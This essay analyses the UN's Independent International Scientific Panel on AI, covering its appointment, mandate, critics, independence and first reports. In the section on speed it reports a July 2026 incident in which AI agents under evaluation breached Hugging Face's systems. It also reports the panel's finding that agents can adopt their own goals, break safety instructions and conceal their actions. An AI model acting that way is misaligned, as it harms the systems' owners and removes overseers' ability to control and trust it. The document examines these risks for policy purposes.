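The UN held its open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so about one in 65 applicants got a seat. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regional groups and from universities, companies, civil society and the technical community. The General Assembly appointed them in a recorded vote, with the United States opposed, and their terms began on 12 February 2026.

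At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Bengio is a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award and led the UK-commissioned international report on AI safety. Ressa is a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate known for her work on press freedom and disinformation. Her election fits the broad range of disciplines the Advisory Body wanted, but it also shows that "scientific panel" describes the membership only loosely.

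### How the UN Panel differs from the proposal

| | Proposed panel (September 2024) | UN Panel (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 30 to 50 members at first | 40 members |
| Term | First term of three to five years, then a review by the Secretary-General | Three years for members; the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate in its 2027–28 session |
| Who appoints | Not stated, but modelled on the Advisory Body, whose members the Secretary-General chose | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
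| Outputs | Annual report, quarterly digests on development, ad hoc reports on emerging issues | Annual summary report, optional thematic briefs |
| Supporting office | Proposed AI office, with help from agencies such as ITU and UNESCO | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with staff from ITU and UNESCO |
| Scope | No stated position on military AI | Non-military only |
| Link to policy dialogue | Findings discussed at a dialogue held twice a year | Annual report presented at a yearly Dialogue |

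The most important difference is that the General Assembly appoints the members. The Advisory Body's strongest argument for a UN panel was inclusion, and this system gives all 193 member states a vote on the panel's membership. If Guterres had appointed the panel alone, governments could more easily have dismissed it as a group of his own advisers.

In practice, the Secretary-General still does most of the choosing. He recommends exactly as many people as there are seats, so governments in effect accept or reject the whole list. But the vote makes the appointments more political. A Secretary-General who wants a list to pass has a reason to avoid even the best-qualified candidates if powerful states dislike them. Governments can also reconsider the panel's mandate at the Compact review, well before the first members' terms end in February 2029. The United Nations calls the panel a "standing"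 mechanism, but members who want it to continue will know that governments are about to decide its future.

Governments have a say over the UN Panel's members and mandate but not over the text of its reports. This is almost the reverse of the IPCC's system, in which governments approve the summaries line by line. The UN Panel's arrangement should make yearly reports feasible and protect individual findings from diplomatic editing, but it also leaves governments freer to ignore a report they never approved.

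The resolution requires only one publication a year, which is more realistic for panel members with other jobs than what the Advisory Body had planned. But it leaves out the quarterly digests, where the Advisory Body had wanted to publish research on whether the world needs an AI agency. The word "non-prescriptive" also makes it harder for the panel to report on gaps in governance, which the Advisory Body had wanted it to do. The thematic briefs could cover urgent developments between annual reports, although the Council on Foreign Relations notes that they get less scientific scrutiny.

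Governments did not fix the proposal's main weakness, the panel's lack of access to company information. The UN Panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the resolution gives it no right to see unpublished safety tests or unreleased models. It also gives the panel no new money from the UN budget. The first draft of the resolution named the UN's digital office, ITU and UNESCO as sources of staff, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. In the final text, governments asked the Secretary-General to find support "within existing resources and mandates", and the same three organisations ended up providing the staff.

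### The other six recommendations

By late 2026, governments had acted most clearly on the policy dialogue and the AI office. The Global Dialogue meets once a year rather than twice, for up to two days, and its agenda in the UN General Assembly resolution omits the voluntary reporting of AI incidents that the Advisory Body had suggested. The UN launched it in September 2025 and scheduled the first full session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva and the next for 2027 in New York. The AI office is the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill leads. It grew out of his earlier office and covers digital technology in general. The other four proposals fared less well in the Compact negotiations. The zero draft had included a global fund with a target of $100 million at launch, but by July 2024 the text only invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options". It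 called on existing standards organisations to work together instead of creating a standards exchange, and it encouraged partnerships and the use of existing programmes instead of a capacity development network. The data framework went to a working group under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, with a progress report due by the General Assembly session that began in September 2026.

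## Objections to the proposal, and what the panel's first year shows

Critics of the UN Panel want different things. The United States wants the UN to stay out of AI governance. Some researchers and commentators would prefer scientists to work at a distance from UN politics, or to concentrate on the risks of AI. Others support the panel but think the world also needs an institution that can check what companies do. The panel's first publications, from July and September 2026, provide some evidence on each dispute.

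### The US objection

On 12 February 2026, the US representative asked the General Assembly for a recorded vote on the panel's members. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She argued the UN should concentrate on its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition. The United States had not forced a vote in August 2025, when the Assembly adopted the panel's terms of reference by consensus.

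The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 member states did not vote. Few governments shared the US objection strongly enough to vote against the panel, but only about 61% of UN members voted to approve the members.

There are also practical doubts about the UN as a host. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American free-market think tank AEI, warns that reports cost money even when their authors are unpaid, and that scientists in poorer countries may lack the resources to take part. It also questions whether the aim is to produce the best possible research or to advance a wide range of UN development goals. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) adds that the panel's secretariat would apparently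 depend on voluntary funding, including from technology firms.

UN agencies also compete with each other. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that agencies fight over mandates as donor money shrinks. On the day the panel published its first report, ITU and a group of political and technology leaders announced a separate AI for Good Global Commission. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, will co-chair it, according to a Reuters story published in The Express Tribune as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The two bodies have different jobs, but a sceptic could reasonably ask why the UN system needs both.

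The claim that the UN is regulating AI is the weakest part of the US case. The panel's reports are non-prescriptive, and the United Nations describes the Dialogue as "not a regulatory or enforcement body". After the vote, Spain's representative argued more broadly that AI creates an interdependence no state can govern alone. The US also counts international security among the UN's core missions, and the panel has since suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. However, governments have barred the panel from studying military AI, which limits how far it can pursue that argument.

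US opposition matters more than the vote suggests. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Two of the panel's 40 members are American, so the US vote has not kept American scientists from joining. A better test of the UN's ability to do this work is whether American companies and government agencies will share unpublished safety results with a panel their government opposes.

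### The case for scientists outside the UN

Governments are more likely to use an assessment if they helped shape it, but scientists are less credible if governments shape it too much. Supporters of an independent assessment think the UN is likely to get this balance wrong. During the negotiations, Iran said that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and others quietly agreed, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger*. A smaller project could choose its own authors and focus on the most dangerous risks instead of covering everything from agriculture to child safety.

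The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads, is already doing similar work. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley, and around a hundred experts contribute to it. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers control the text. They published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The reports cover only general-purpose AI: what it can do, what risks it creates and how developers and governments can manage them.

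The narrower approach has produced useful warnings. On 20 February 2026, before the UN Panel had met, Bengio identified the rapid rise of AI agents as a key emerging risk. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records that these systems can work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with each other, all of which reduces human oversight. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

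The UN Panel took the most widely reported idea in its preliminary report, the "evidence dilemma", from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The dilemma is that policymakers can act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. Since Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, the agreement between the two reports is not strong independent confirmation. This overlap also raises the question of what a second assessment adds.

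The UN Panel may add to Bengio's other report by covering subjects that a report on the safety of advanced AI could easily omit. For example, it described machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It also estimated that more than 1,000 languages have the foundations needed for useful AI tools but still lack those tools. The panel may also carry more political weight, because the General Assembly appointed it and Bengio's other report has no comparable vote behind it.

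The two projects could divide the work, with the smaller one covering advanced AI in depth and the UN Panel covering the rest. So far, though, the UN Panel has also covered advanced AI, and its first brief was about loss of control. The next editions should show whether the two differ enough. If the UN Panel reaches few conclusions of its own, and governments outside the richer countries use its work no more than the smaller project's, the case for a second assessment will look weak.

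### The case for an institution with powers

Guterres himself now wants more than an assessment. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked member states to develop, within a year, "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks. He wanted "independent and credible oversight" to back it, according to *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), an Al Jazeera story republished by Dominican Republic Post. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

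Others at the summit made similar demands. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. They also called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the Global South.

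Some industry leaders have also asked for restraint. OpenAI suggested a body like the IAEA in 2023, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for AI development to slow down. A call for a slowdown is not a call for an inspectorate, but companies and governments would have little reason to trust their rivals to slow down unless someone could check that they had.

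The UN Panel's findings strengthen this case. Its members wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that most countries do not have the expertise to assess the most capable models. Describing these problems in a report does not give anyone access to a model. The Advisory Body had written that states might need an agency if there were a prospect of uncontrollable AI systems. In September 2026, the panel found that stopping the July incident does not guarantee that humans can reliably control AI agents today. That finding comes close to the Advisory Body's threshold, although the panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

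The main obstacle is political. The United States objects even to an advisory panel, so it is unlikely to accept international inspectors. Al Jazeera judged that international regulation "appears distant" while the United States and China compete, and reported that American technology executives had agreed to a voluntary code of conduct in September. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

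Guterres was also vaguer about the institution he wanted than he had been in 2023, when he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA. A "framework" could be a binding treaty or a list of principles. By the end of November 2027, it should be clear whether states have agreed to let outsiders test powerful models before release, and whether the United States and China are among them. Without both countries, even an institution with formal powers could inspect few of the leading developers.

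### Independence from governments, companies and the UN

Guterres told members at the panel's first meeting that their assessments would be independent of "any Government, company or institution, including the United Nations" (United Nations, 2026). The panel has been more independent of some of these than of others.

The early evidence on government influence is fairly encouraging. Oweke explained for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries had wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and a greater role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting panel writes its own text and has confirmed that the UN does not review or approve its findings.

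The selection of members is more open to dispute. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained in February because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated and could only vote on the whole list. It accused the expert of close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank.

The panel's independence from companies is harder to judge. Oweke counted four members with primary jobs at large American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. The Advisory Body had a similar share, with five company employees among its 39 members.

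In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the lack of information about the panel's funding and its members' interests. Virginia Dignum had helped to propose the panel as a member of the Advisory Body. The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. It did not publish the amounts, any conditions or its members' declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was "not evidence of capture".

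Two months later, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders have no good way to rule that out when a panel assesses those companies and keeps its members' declarations private.

The panel is probably least independent of the UN. According to Oweke, member states did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies. The digital office coordinates the work anyway. In its preliminary report, the panel called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. That may be good advice, but it is awkward coming from a panel that relies on a UN office for support.

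The disclaimer in the preliminary report repeats the Advisory Body's almost word for word, so readers again cannot tell who disagreed or about what. The omission is more serious for the UN Panel, because its task includes documenting scientific disagreement. Tucker and colleagues argued that the panel should present competing views instead of playing down their differences.

Part of the problem is that governments never wrote rules of procedure for the UN Panel, so it has to write its own. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions. In February, the United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences, and to publish the procedures. Publishing them, along with itemised declarations of interest, would resolve much of the dispute. The European Medicines Agency already keeps a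 searchable database of its experts' declarations, which the Panel could use as a model.

### Speed

The panel has worked far faster than the IPCC. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, just under four months later. The report cited some data from 28 May.

The panel also responded to events. On 21 September, about two months after the Hugging Face breach, it released a thematic brief on the subject. In July it had listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as likely topics for briefs, so it evidently changed its plans. It summarised its conclusions in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026):

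- Three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: an AI system with a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.
- The immediate lesson was a failure of basic cybersecurity, but the graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, break safety instructions and conceal their actions.
- Incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, which aviation and medicine already use, offer a starting point but may not be enough for more capable agents.

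The panel separated this evidence of what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents, and it did not treat uncertainty about the future as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

The panel's brief is better than the Advisory Body's critics might have expected from 40 part-time volunteers. But the panel released it as an "advance unedited version" and has not explained how outside experts review its work. The brief's account of a company's internal evaluation also depends on what that company and other investigators chose to disclose. The quality of this fast work will become clearer when later investigations confirm or contradict the brief, and when the panel corrects it or stands by it in the next annual report.

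### Breadth

The preliminary report covers seven domains:

- AI science
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance

The chapter on these domains is about 18 pages long, and fewer than two of those pages cover the economy. At this length, the panel can identify important questions but can rarely examine the evidence for competing answers. Some of the most useful passages describe what scientists do not know, such as whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy.

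Critics disagree about which subjects the panel should have given more space. AEI worried that development goals would displace focused research on safety. Tucker and colleagues saw nearly the opposite problem in the panel's report, which they said emphasised advanced AI and catastrophic risk and gave much less attention to the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, and asked the panel to explain how it ranks topics.

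Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objected to the panel's definition of AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026). The panel described AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from "experience represented by data". He noted that the OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and the UN panel left out objectives altogether. Salvaggio argued that the panel's wording hides the people who choose the data, set the targets and release the product, and that countries without their own AI researchers might copy the definition into policy. He wanted the panel to follow the IPCC, which states plainly that human activity causes global warming.

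Salvaggio is right about the definition but overstates how far it shapes the report. As he acknowledged, the panel also wrote that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. He attributes deceptive behaviour to developers prompting models in ways that allow for lying. That explanation fits the July incident less well, since the panel found a misaligned goal in a real system and blamed training methods. But the panel's September statement supports his broader complaint, because the panel wrote that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" without saying who overlooked them.

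The panel could answer Salvaggio by naming developers in its next definition. The argument about breadth is harder to resolve, but if the panel published its method for choosing topics, readers could at least see whether it emphasised advanced AI out of considered judgement or because of who its members are.

### Effect on governments

"We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said when the panel launched its report, and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. Its purpose, GDN Online reported, was to discuss how to set rules, not to forge a treaty, which made it a poor test of whether governments would listen. Press accounts of the report's launch, the Geneva meeting and the Barbados summit describe appeals to governments, but no laws or policies adopted because of the panel.

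The closest the panel has come to a result is Guterres's call in November for independent ways to evaluate powerful AI and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. His call resembles what the panel had discussed in September. But he had wanted a watchdog long before the panel existed, so the panel may have given him better evidence for a view he already held.

Five months is too short to expect new laws, and this kind of influence is hard to trace. The panel's next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists for May 2027. Signs of real influence would include a regulator citing the panel in a rule, a government asking it for a brief before making a decision, or the Dialogue's co-chairs using its findings in the "common understandings" they have to draft. More speeches quoting its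 warnings would be weaker evidence, because they would show only that diplomats have read it.
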